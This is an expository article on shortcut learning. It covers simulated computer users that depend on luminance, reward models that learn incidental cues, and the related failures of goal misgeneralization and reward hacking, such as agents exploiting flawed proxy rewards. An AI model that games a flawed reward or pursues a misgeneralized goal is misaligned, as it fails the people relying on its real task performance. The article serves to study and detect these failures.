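# Shortcut learning from rendering artifacts in reinforcement-learning agents, its analogue in reward models and policies, and how to detect it

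## Shortcuts, policies and reward models

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning system relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but does not make the answer right. This feature is called the cue, and the feature that does make the answer right is the task feature. Most research on the fault concerns image classifiers, which may recognise a cow by the grass under it. An agent that learns from rendered images may likewise come to depend on a rendering artifact, a property of the drawing that nobody meant to be part of the task, such as the brightness of the background. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, report such a dependence in 247 simulated computer users. Reward models, the networks that engineers train to score behaviour, may have the same fault, and its effects can spread to other systems trained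 on their scores.

### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it to raise its expected return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the return as the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In the simulated users of Selder and colleagues, the observation includes a greyscale image of 120 by 80 pixels, and the actions drive the muscles of a model arm. The reward for pointing combines the distance from fingertip to target, a penalty for effort and a bonus for holding the fingertip inside the target. It does not specify which features of the image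 the agent should use to find the target.

A programmer can write down a reward for pointing. Nobody knows how to write one down for a helpful answer to a question. The usual remedy is to show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and fit a network to the record. That network is the reward model. The common recipe, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out, is the Bradley-Terry model. The network gives each response a score r, and the model assumes that

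P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives about 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives about 0.98. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The network's weights are trained to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The difference r(preferred) − r(rejected) is called the reward margin. A second stage of training then adjusts a policy to maximise its score from the reward model minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy.

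The loss falls whenever the margin on the recorded pairs grows, whatever the cause. If most of the preferred responses share some incidental trait, a network can lower its loss by giving higher scores to responses with that trait.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one is right. Alice's software assistant infers a reward from two of her past flight bookings, as a weighted sum of cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, meaning she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. Both times she took a non-stop flight over alternatives with a stop. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 also predict both choices perfectly, but an assistant with those weights will seek out expensive night flights.

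### Where the term comes from

The word "shortcut" in its present sense goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They brought together problems that researchers had been studying separately under names like dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language and was in fact reading the faces of its questioners.)

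Their definition starts with every possible decision rule for a task and excludes those that fail on the training data. It also excludes rules that overfit, meaning they fit the training data but fail on fresh examples from the same source. The remaining rules will all do well on a standard benchmark. A shortcut is a remaining rule that fails when the data change systematically in a way that leaves the intended rule working. Data that differ in this way from the training data are "out of distribution".

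In their illustration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. It could also have solved the training set by using shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

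A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of data, from shortcuts, which occur when a model uses those correlations. A model may not use a spurious correlation in its training data, so finding one does not show that the model has learned a shortcut. The survey also stresses that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. Water in the background is a spurious cue for recognising waterbirds, but it would be a relevant feature for classifying habitats.

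### Why the ordinary test misses it

The usual way to test a trained model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure performance on it afterwards. This detects overfitting but not shortcuts, because a random split puts the same correlation in both parts. If the cue and the task feature agree on every test item, a rule that uses the cue gives the same answers as a rule that uses the task feature, so no score computed from those answers can distinguish them. Collecting a larger test set in the same way does not help.

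Medical imaging has a well-documented case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on two of the systems reached 0.931 on held-out patients from those two, but 0.815 on patients from the third.

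Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from one training hospital system and 1.2% from the other. Ranking patients by hospital system alone already scored 0.861, and networks could identify the system from the image more than 99.9% of the time. When the jointly trained network was tested within one system at a time, where knowing the system doesn't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733. A good part of its 0.931 score must have come from telling the two patient populations apart.

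Zech and colleagues then deliberately strengthened the cue by assembling training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a roughly tenfold difference in rate between the hospitals. The ordinary test score rose, but performance on the third hospital system did not improve. This evidence is limited, since the third system had only 39 positive images and the hospitals may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Still, it gives a reason to doubt held-out scores, because the model scored higher when the cue was more useful.

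Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, give a starker example. They overlaid handwritten digits with textures and trained simple classifiers on fixed image representations. When each digit always had its own texture during training, the classifiers averaged 0.987 accuracy on a test that kept the pairing. On images where digit and texture disagreed, accuracy fell to 0.005, and the classifiers named the texture's digit 97.5% of the time. When texture matched digit only at chance during training, accuracy was 0.617 on the first test and 0.589 on the second. Choosing a classifier by the first test alone would therefore have favored the one that ignores the digit. Because the representations were fixed, the experiment shows how readily a classifier picks up a cue, but not how a whole network would have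 developed.

A crossed test exposes the shortcut by breaking the pairing between task and cue that the policy saw in training. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) describe one for robots that follow written instructions in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. Training contains only the pairs (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B), where T is the instructed task and Z is an irrelevant visual cue. The test presents (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). A robust policy carries out the instructed task, while a shortcut policy carries out the task that was paired with the cue in training. Gerigk and colleagues also count how often the robot attempts the cue's task, separately from how often it fails. The separate count is necessary because a robot that freezes in an unfamiliar scene fails the test without showing that it follows the cue.

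### Two neighbours: goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

Writers often confuse "shortcut" with two other terms. Shortcut learning concerns which feature a system uses, so it applies even to a classifier that has no goals and earns no reward.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth nothing, so the reward correctly specifies the intended goal. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end. The formal definition requires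 that reward in the new environment is low and that the agent's path is more probable if the agent is optimising some reward than if it is an unoptimised device.

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it still followed capably and accumulated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. The agent also failed when its view was flipped upside down, but there it got stuck, which is incompetence.

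Varied training environments help prevent shortcut learning only if they vary the feature the shortcut relies on. The CoinRun training levels were randomly generated and differed in many ways, but the coin was always in the same place. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still finds the failure in grid worlds under domain randomization, the standard practice of randomly varying the training environment.

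Reward hacking begins with a flawed reward. A common example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circles for power-ups instead of finishing the course. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a household wants three rooms clean and values them equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1 by the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 by the proxy and 2 in truth. Hackability means only that reward hacking could happen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen baseline policy.

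In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by whether the bad behaviour scores well under the reward used in training. The boat's behaviour does, while the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

The borders between these failures are not always sharp. Shah and colleagues are willing to count the pneumonia network as goal misgeneralization, with "detect the hospital" as its unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues are more reserved, because goals are hard to separate from capabilities in a system that only labels things. Their reserve seems right, since calling the hospital a goal rather than a cue predicts no additional errors. Ye and colleagues treat reward hacking in language models as a form of shortcut behaviour. They have a point, because a shortcut can lead to reward hacking. A reward model picks up a shortcut from human comparisons, its scores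 become a flawed reward, and a policy trained on those scores exploits the flaw. But the shortcut is in the reward model and the hacking is in the policy, so evidence of the shortcut does not show that any policy has exploited it. The failures can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an agent may receive an imperfect goal and then generalise badly from it.

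### What would count as the same fault

A brittle policy or biased reward model should count as a case of shortcut learning only if it meets four conditions.

1. The cue predicts success in training.
2. The cue is not what makes the answer or action right.
3. When the cue points to one answer and the task feature to another, behaviour follows the cue.
4. The ordinary test score does not reveal this.

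A policy succeeds when it earns reward, and a reward model succeeds when it agrees with the human choice. The crossed case for a reward model is a pair in which the worse response has the cue. A model that follows the cue scores the better response below the worse one, which gives a negative margin. Measuring the model can't settle whether the cue makes an answer right, because that is a judgement about the task.

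CoinRun meets all four conditions, with the end of the level as the cue. The pneumonia study comes close, because the hospital predicts disease without causing it and the ordinary score hid the network's dependence on the hospital. But Zech and colleagues never put the cue and the disease in direct conflict, for instance by adding the high-pneumonia hospital's markings to a healthy patient's X-ray. Their evidence that the network relied on the hospital is good but indirect.

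## What luminance did to 247 simulated users

Designers usually learn whether a button is too small or a menu too far away by watching people use the interface. Such studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers in human-computer interaction want to run part of them on simulated users, which are agents that learn to operate an interface by controlling a model of a human body. They compare these agents to crash test dummies. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) lists some successes of body models in this field, including predicting how people type on a virtual keyboard and point at moving targets in mid-air.

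Testing an interface with simulated users is informative only if their performance depends on the interface. Selder and colleagues asked whether performance instead depends on the arbitrary shades of grey used to draw it.

### The arm, the camera and the tasks

The study builds on User-in-the-Box, an open-source framework that Ikkala, Fischer and colleagues (2022) presented in *Breathing Life Into Biomechanical User Models*. Its arm model comes from biomechanics research and runs in MuJoCo, a fast physics simulator. Ikkala and colleagues disabled two wrist movements and 24 muscles, mostly ones that move the fingers, which left five joint movements and 26 muscles. The index finger stays extended. At every step the policy outputs one number per muscle, which raises or lowers that muscle's activation.

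The agent receives images from a fixed camera 20 cm above the torso, roughly where the head would be. A simulated body sense supplies the joint angles, their velocities and accelerations, the state of each muscle and the exact position of the fingertip. In the original pointing task, the agent also received the number of milliseconds its fingertip had spent inside the target. A small convolutional network condenses the image, a separate layer processes the other inputs, and two further layers combine the results. Because the body sense supplies the fingertip's position, the agent needs the image to find the target but not its own hand.

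Ikkala and colleagues gave their pointing and tracking agents only a depth image, so those agents could see how far away things were but not their colour. Selder and colleagues used greyscale images instead, with 0 for black and 1 for white. They assigned one luminance to the background, one to the "objects" (the target and the arm together), and one to the distractor if the scene had one.

In the pointing task, a target sphere appears at a random place in a 30 by 30 cm square, 55 cm in front of the agent. The arm starts hanging down. To succeed, the agent must bring its fingertip inside the sphere and hold it there for a set time, all within four seconds. In the tracking task, the target moves, and the score is the average distance between the fingertip and the target's centre over ten seconds, so lower is better.

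Each task came in three versions: one with no distractor, one with a static distractor of the same shape as the target, and one with a moving distractor. The moving distractor followed a wave-like path in pointing and mirrored the target's motion in tracking. The distractor never contributed to success. The background luminance stayed at 0.25 whenever a distractor was present.

The reward was the framework's default. For pointing, Ikkala and colleagues define it as follows, where d is the distance from the fingertip to the target's surface and the effort term is the sum of the squared muscle controls:

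- 8 − effort, when the agent hits the target
- 0 − effort, while the fingertip is inside the target
- (e^(−10d) − 1)/10 − effort, otherwise

Apart from effort, a step outside the target lowers the reward by at most 0.1, and a hit adds 8. The formula doesn't include luminance.

Selder and colleagues trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 14 million steps in the pointing task and 25 million in the tracking task. Each agent saw only one combination of luminances during training. Training one agent takes 12 hours of computing, so training all 247 took nearly 3,000 hours.

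### Performance on the training luminances

Without a distractor, the agents learned both tasks in every combination of luminances. Pointing success ranged from 70% to 100%, and oddly, the best pointing agents were mostly those whose target and background had similar luminance. A black target on a black background gave the best results in both pointing and tracking, though the other combinations in tracking differed little and showed no consistent trend. But a white target on a white background reduced pointing success to as little as 70%, so low contrast can't explain the better results.

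In *Contrast Computation for Improved Visibility and User Experience in Educational Interfaces*, Olejnik-Krugly, Lewandowska and colleagues describe contrast as a key factor in whether users notice the parts of an interface at all, so an agent that does best with black on black is at the very least a strange substitute for a person.

When a static distractor was added, success in pointing fell as the luminances of target and distractor approached each other, and tracking needed even more contrast than pointing. The pointing result is to be expected, because the two spheres have the same shape and neither moves, so only luminance distinguishes the target. If both have the same luminance, even a perfect agent can only guess, or try one sphere and then the other.

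Luminance largely stopped mattering when the distractor moved. Selder and colleagues attribute this to motion, which gives the agents a second way to tell the objects apart. Only agents in moving conditions could see motion, because they received a tenth of a second of recent images, while those in static conditions received a single frame.

The explanation works well for pointing, where the target stands still and the distractor moves. It works less well for tracking. There the target always moves, so motion should distinguish it from a static distractor, yet luminance mattered when the distractor was static. Perhaps those agents saw only single frames, but the paper is unclear on this. Luminance had little effect when the distractor mirrored the target. Both objects move in that case, so the agents must have used something other than the mere presence of motion to tell them apart.

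### Changing the luminance after training

Selder and colleagues then tested the trained agents on luminances not used in training. The black-on-black agents, which had the best training scores, were the least robust. In pointing, their success collapsed after even minor changes in luminance. Agents were generally more robust in tracking, but the black-on-black agents were again the least robust.

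Other agents coped better, as long as the test preserved the luminance ordering from training. If the target had been darker than the background in training, agents did best when it was still darker, and likewise for lighter targets. With a static distractor, preserving the luminance order of target and distractor also helped. Selder and colleagues conclude that robustness depends largely on this ordering, not on matching the absolute values.

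The first half of that conclusion has good support. The second half is too strong, because their results with distractors show that absolute luminance values matter too. In pointing with a moving distractor, and in tracking with either a moving or a static one, success changed little across distractor luminances but dropped when the target's luminance moved too far from its training value. In pointing with a static distractor, agents did best when the test luminances stayed near the training values.

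The effect of order is also hard to separate from the effect of distance, because a test that reverses the order of the luminances will often be further from the training scene than one that preserves it. Suppose an agent is trained with the target at 0.4 and the background at 0.6. Testing it at 0.2 and 0.8 keeps the order, while testing it at 0.6 and 0.4 reverses it, but both tests move each luminance by 0.2. If the agent passes the first test and fails the second, distance can't be the reason. Selder and colleagues present their results as heatmaps and report no comparison at matched distances, so we don't know how much of the effect is due to order alone.

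### How does an agent see black on black?

The agents did best when target and background both had luminance zero, which should have made the target invisible. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how they did this.

Lighting is one possible answer. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists a surface's shine as a setting separate from its colour, and ROS's *Struct MjcfMaterial*, which documents robotics software that reads MuJoCo's files, gives the two shine settings default values of 0.5. A pure black sphere could therefore have a pale highlight that makes it stand out faintly from its surroundings. This would also fit the poor result for white on white, since a highlight cannot make a white pixel any whiter. But this is an inference from how the simulator works, because Selder and colleagues do not describe their lighting or materials.

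The pointing agents may instead have done the task without seeing the target. In the original framework, the target's radius varied between 5 and 15 cm. If Selder and colleagues kept those sizes, an agent that held its fingertip at the centre of the square would be inside the target in about 38% of trials. If they also kept the count of milliseconds spent inside the target, an agent could sweep across the square and stop when the count began to rise. Such an agent might well fail once anything visible appeared in an image that had always been black.

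Blind search cannot explain the tracking result, though. The original tracking task has no such count, and its target moves along a mixture of five sine waves, so an agent that couldn't see the target would have no way to follow it. Since black on black was the best combination there too, a visible trace of the target seems the more likely explanation. The raw pixel values of a single frame would probably show whether there was one.

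### The non-zero-pixel conjecture

Selder and colleagues suggest that black backgrounds coincide with high performance and poor robustness because the agents may have learned to treat every pixel above zero as "object" and every pixel at zero as "background". This rule is simpler to compute than finding edges, which would make learning faster. It would also fail as soon as the background turned grey, because every pixel would then count as object.

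They conjecture this but did not test it. The conjecture is reasonable for a light target on a black background. For a black target on a black background, it also depends on something like the highlight, because the rule would count a target drawn entirely at zero as background.

The conjecture also predicts the damage from a brighter background but not the damage from a brighter target. In the pointing results, moving *either* element away from black sharply reduced success. But if the target is brightened and the background stays black, all of the target's pixels are above zero, so an agent following the rule should do at least as well as before.

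The black-background explanation also doesn't cover the agents trained with black objects on a background of 0.25, which were brittle even though their background was never zero. They might have learned the reverse rule, that zero means "object", but then the explanation is no longer about black backgrounds. The common factor in the results is that black was somewhere in the training scene. Why this matters so much is still unknown. Selder and colleagues published the trained agents as an open dataset, so other researchers can vary target and background separately without training new agents.

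### Did the agents learn a shortcut?

The data are not enough to conclude that these agents learned luminance ordering instead of the structure of the task.

In pointing with a static distractor, an agent trains with a target that is always darker than the distractor, then is tested with a target that is lighter. If it points at the darker sphere in the test, it is doing what earned reward in training. Nothing else in the scene identifies the target, so luminance ordering was the task feature, and the test has in effect changed the task. A person who had practised on the same scenes would make the same mistake.

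The scenes without a distractor are a better place to look for a shortcut, because they contain only one sphere and an agent could find it by its shape whatever its luminance. An agent that relies on a particular luminance or order in these scenes is therefore relying on a rendering artifact. The ordinary score also doesn't reveal the problem, since the agents with the best training scores were the ones that collapsed.

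These scenes contain no second object that the cue could wrongly pick out, so an agent's failure doesn't show that it was following the cue. A network that had learned something sensible about shape might also produce useless output when its input changed in an unfamiliar way. The same limit applies to a robot that freezes in an unfamiliar scene. Selder and colleagues report success rates and distances, but not where the unsuccessful agents put their fingers.

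The study therefore shows that these agents depend on rendering and that this dependence does not appear in their training scores. A learned shortcut is a plausible interpretation of the results in scenes without distractors, but the wrong one for pointing with a static distractor.

### How far to trust the numbers

Each pointing agent had 20 test trials. If an agent succeeds in 14 of them, its measured success rate is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about ten percentage points. Its true rate could easily be 55% or 85%. Perfect scores are uncertain too, since an agent with a true rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 trials. Ikkala and colleagues evaluated their pointing agent on 1,400 trials, and it completed 1,395.

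The difference between two neighbouring heatmap cells, or the ranking of several good agents, may therefore be noise. The broad patterns are more reliable because they hold across many agents, and a collapse from near-perfect success is far too large to be noise of this kind.

Training also introduces chance, because networks with different random starting weights, or seeds, may learn different things from the same scenes. Selder and colleagues repeated their first pointing experiments, which varied background and object luminance, with three seeds. They found minimal deviations and used a single seed for the rest. This is understandable at 12 hours per agent, but the check doesn't cover tracking or any scene with a distractor. Some agents trained on pixels prefer different colours depending on the seed, so stability in the simplest condition is weak evidence of stability in the others.

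A less obvious limitation is that the target and the arm always shared a luminance, so any test that brightened the target also brightened the arm. The agent probably got its fingertip position from the body sense and did not need to see the arm, but a large bright shape moving through the image could still have disturbed the network. The experiment therefore can't show whether the change to the target or the change to the arm hurt performance.

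Selder and colleagues list further limits. They used only greyscale, so colour might introduce similar biases or provide additional cues. The distractors had fixed sizes, shapes and movement patterns. All the agents used the same vision network, and a different one might have behaved differently. Above all, no people took part, so the study cannot show whether the agents' sensitivity to luminance resembles anything in human perception.

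### Testing interfaces with simulated users

Suppose a company wants to know whether its interface is easier to use in a dark or a light theme. It might train one simulated user on each and compare their scores. The agent trained on the dark theme may score higher simply because black backgrounds are easier for its network to learn, and the company would then credit the dark theme with an advantage that no human user will notice. Or the company might train a single agent on the dark theme and test it on both. That agent may do very badly on the light theme because of a fault in the agent, which the company could mistake for a fault in the design. Selder and colleagues write that an agent trained on black is "effectively a different agent" from one trained on grey.

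Earlier checks on simulated users offer little protection against this, because they tested movement. Ikkala and colleagues showed that their pointing agent obeyed Fitts' law, which says that the time to reach a target grows with log₂(D/W + 1), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The law explained more than 95% of the variation in average movement time between groups of trials. They also compared the agent's joint angles with those of one human user and found similar patterns, though the agent moved somewhat faster. But the agent saw only depth, so we can't infer from these results how people respond to a grey button on a black screen.

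There are other signs that simulated users may do the right thing for the wrong reason. In another User-in-the-Box task, a screen shows a colour and the agent must press the button of that colour. Ikkala and colleagues suspected that their agent had learned where the buttons were from its body sense and did not need to see them. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up by training agents on a version in which the buttons shifted by 10 cm at random. The image of the buttons had significantly more influence on these agents' networks than on those of agents trained with static buttons. This supports the suspicion without proving it, partly because the agents with moving buttons hardly learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the others. A more direct test would be to move the buttons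 for an agent trained on static ones and see whether it presses where they used to be.

The field has no agreed way to decide whether a simulated user is good enough. *Mind & Motion* (2025) calls for a consensus on how to evaluate user simulations, and doubts that one benchmark could fit all their uses. *SIM2VR* (2024) removes one source of error by training agents directly in the virtual-reality application that people use, rather than in the simplified copies used in earlier work. The agent then sees the real rendering, but it can still become dependent on that rendering, which the next update to the application may change.

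The problem extends beyond simulated arms to AI assistants, which developers often test with language models playing the customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with real participants from four countries on a set of retail tasks. An assistant's measured success varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Part of the score therefore reflects the simulated user rather than the assistant, although the cause has nothing to do with luminance.

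Selder and colleagues recommend being sceptical of any simulated user trained on a single fixed appearance, and testing the agent under at least a small set of luminance variations before drawing conclusions about an interface. Such testing is their best advice, because it requires no further training and would have exposed the black-on-black agents immediately. They also recommend training with mid-range luminances instead of pure black or white. The evidence for avoiding black is strong, but the evidence for avoiding white is weaker and rests mainly on lower performance.

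Selder and colleagues suggest that dynamic tasks inherently produce more valid simulated users, because moving targets and distractors made the agents less dependent on contrast. But an agent could be unaffected by luminance and still behave nothing like a person, and luminance does affect people. Training on many appearances at once is another obvious remedy. Selder and colleagues did not try it, and they warn that it might lengthen training.

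## Why agents trained on pixels settle on one cue rather than another

A network that learns from images can usually earn the same reward by using any of several features. Which one it comes to rely on depends on how well each predicts success, how easily the network can read it from the input, and chance. A model with only two inputs is enough to show the effects of the last two.

### Two inputs that are both right

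Suppose a label y is either +1 or −1, and a model receives the inputs a·y and b·y. Either input alone determines y, and the two differ only in size. The model's prediction is their weighted sum, (a·w₁ + b·w₂)·y, which is correct on every example whenever a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, including pairs where one weight is zero and the model uses only the other input.

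Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. Write e = 1 − a·w₁ − b·w₂ for the remaining error. Each step then changes w₁ in proportion to a·e and w₂ in proportion to b·e. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio a to b throughout training, and they stop moving when e reaches zero, at

w₁ = a / (a² + b²) and w₂ = b / (a² + b²).

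An input's contribution to the prediction is its weight times its size. The weight is itself proportional to the input's size, so the two contributions are in the ratio a² to b².

With a = 1 and b = 3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and the second input supplies 90% of the prediction. Flipping the sign of the second input in an example labeled +1 changes the prediction from 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The model then gets the example wrong, even though the first input still identifies the label perfectly.

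This is a small instance of a general result that Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) use to think about agents in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. When many solutions fit a linear problem equally well, gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A larger input needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output, so this solution relies more on large inputs.

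The initial weights also affect which rule the model learns. Suppose the weights start at 0.9 and −0.3 instead of zero. The first prediction is still zero, because 0.9 − 3 × 0.3 = 0, so the error is the same as before and training makes the same updates. These add 0.1 and 0.3 to the weights, which end at 1 and 0. This model ignores the second input and passes the flipped test, even though the two models make identical predictions on the training data at every step. This is one way a different random seed can lead to a different rule.

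### Cues that predict less well but are easier to read

Real cues are rarely perfect, so a network may have to trade how reliably a feature indicates the label against how easily it can extract that feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data with two noisy features and made one more available by multiplying it by a constant, much like b in the example above. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of both features, so they measured how much more a network relied on the more available one than the ideal classifier did.

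When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks had a larger bias. In images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one feature, a standard image classifier also relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels. This may be why image classifiers so often use backgrounds. In bird photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour made classifiers more accurate on images where the background did not match the bird.

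Hermann and colleagues also found almost no such bias in purely linear models, which seems to contradict the two-input example. The results differ because the inputs in that example have no noise. With two perfect inputs, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data, and the relative size of the inputs determines which pair training reaches. If each input has some noise of its own, only one pair is best. Tripling an input then cuts its best weight to a third, so its contribution is the same once training has finished. Adding one nonlinear layer brought the bias back.

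Availability changes what a network learns first, even where it doesn't change the final solution. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse idealised networks in which the error on a feature shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the network responds to that feature. If λ is nine times larger for the cue than for the task feature, the error on the cue falls to about 0.01% of its starting value by the time the error on the task feature has fallen to 37%. They also find that a cue shared by most of the training examples keeps a large influence after training ends.

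Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine the two factors in one inequality. If the cue agrees with the label in a share α of the training examples, a network learns the cue first when

(strength of cue) × (2α − 1) > (strength of task feature).

At 95% agreement, the cue needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the task feature. At 75% it must be more than twice as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough. The proof covers only the early part of training in an idealised network. It also leaves "strength" undefined, so the inequality is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for predicting any particular case.

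More training data can change which cue a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, which favours the rule that needs the fewest bits in total to describe it and to correct its mistakes on every example. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and a shape rule takes 1,100, but correcting the colour rule's mistakes takes half a bit more per example. The colour rule then needs fewer bits in total up to 2,000 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer beyond that. When Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, the networks switched from colour to shape as the data grew. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

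However, the switch happens only if the cue makes more mistakes than the task feature. If the cue is perfect throughout training, more data of the same kind will never make the harder rule preferable. This was the case in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went for the gem, apparently favouring colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why.

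They first noticed that shrinking the original images to the agents' resolution made line objects disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used a smaller maze, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent. Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line.

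The cue an agent settles on probably depends on how computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one, and nothing in training favours one over the other. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid cannot see a red line, so it will go to the yellow gem whether or not it has learned anything about shape.

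To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. This choice indicates which grid an agent mainly uses. In a regression, it explained 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, so it accounted for much of their apparent preference for colour or shape.

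That leaves 44% unexplained. An agent that uses the red grid can see both the red line and the yellow gem, so the grid alone can't explain which one it chooses. Shape may also play a part. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned the shape while also favouring green.

All these agents went through the same training procedure and differed only in random seed. The seed sets both the starting weights and the mazes the agent trains on, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. The trained policies are still an example of underspecification, because agents that were equally good at reaching the yellow line had learned different rules for finding it.

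Ramanauskas and Şimşek found rarer differences when they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. They also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some oddity. Still, each test used 1,000 mazes, so measurement error is an implausible explanation for this agent's strong preference. A developer who tests one trained agent may therefore learn little about the next one trained by the same procedure.

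### Timers and wall colours

Song and colleagues use the term "observational overfitting" for agents that fit irrelevant properties of their observations. Their motivating example is an agent that played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where it earned reward for the distance the character ran to the right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds. Both change with progress through a level. The clouds slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards, and because the levels play out the same way each time, the timer indicates roughly what comes next.

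An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target reward of 5,000 in training. This shows that the timer was sufficient for the training levels, but not that an agent with the full image relied on it. Blacking out the scoreboard during training gives better evidence of that reliance, because it raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are modest but probably real.

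*Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers, 2024) provides a clearer case because the experimenters planted the cue themselves. Agents had to find objects such as a fridge or a bed in simulated three-room houses. In training, kitchens always had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. In new houses with the same colours, an agent found its target 68% of the time. Repainting only the target's room reduced this to 30%.

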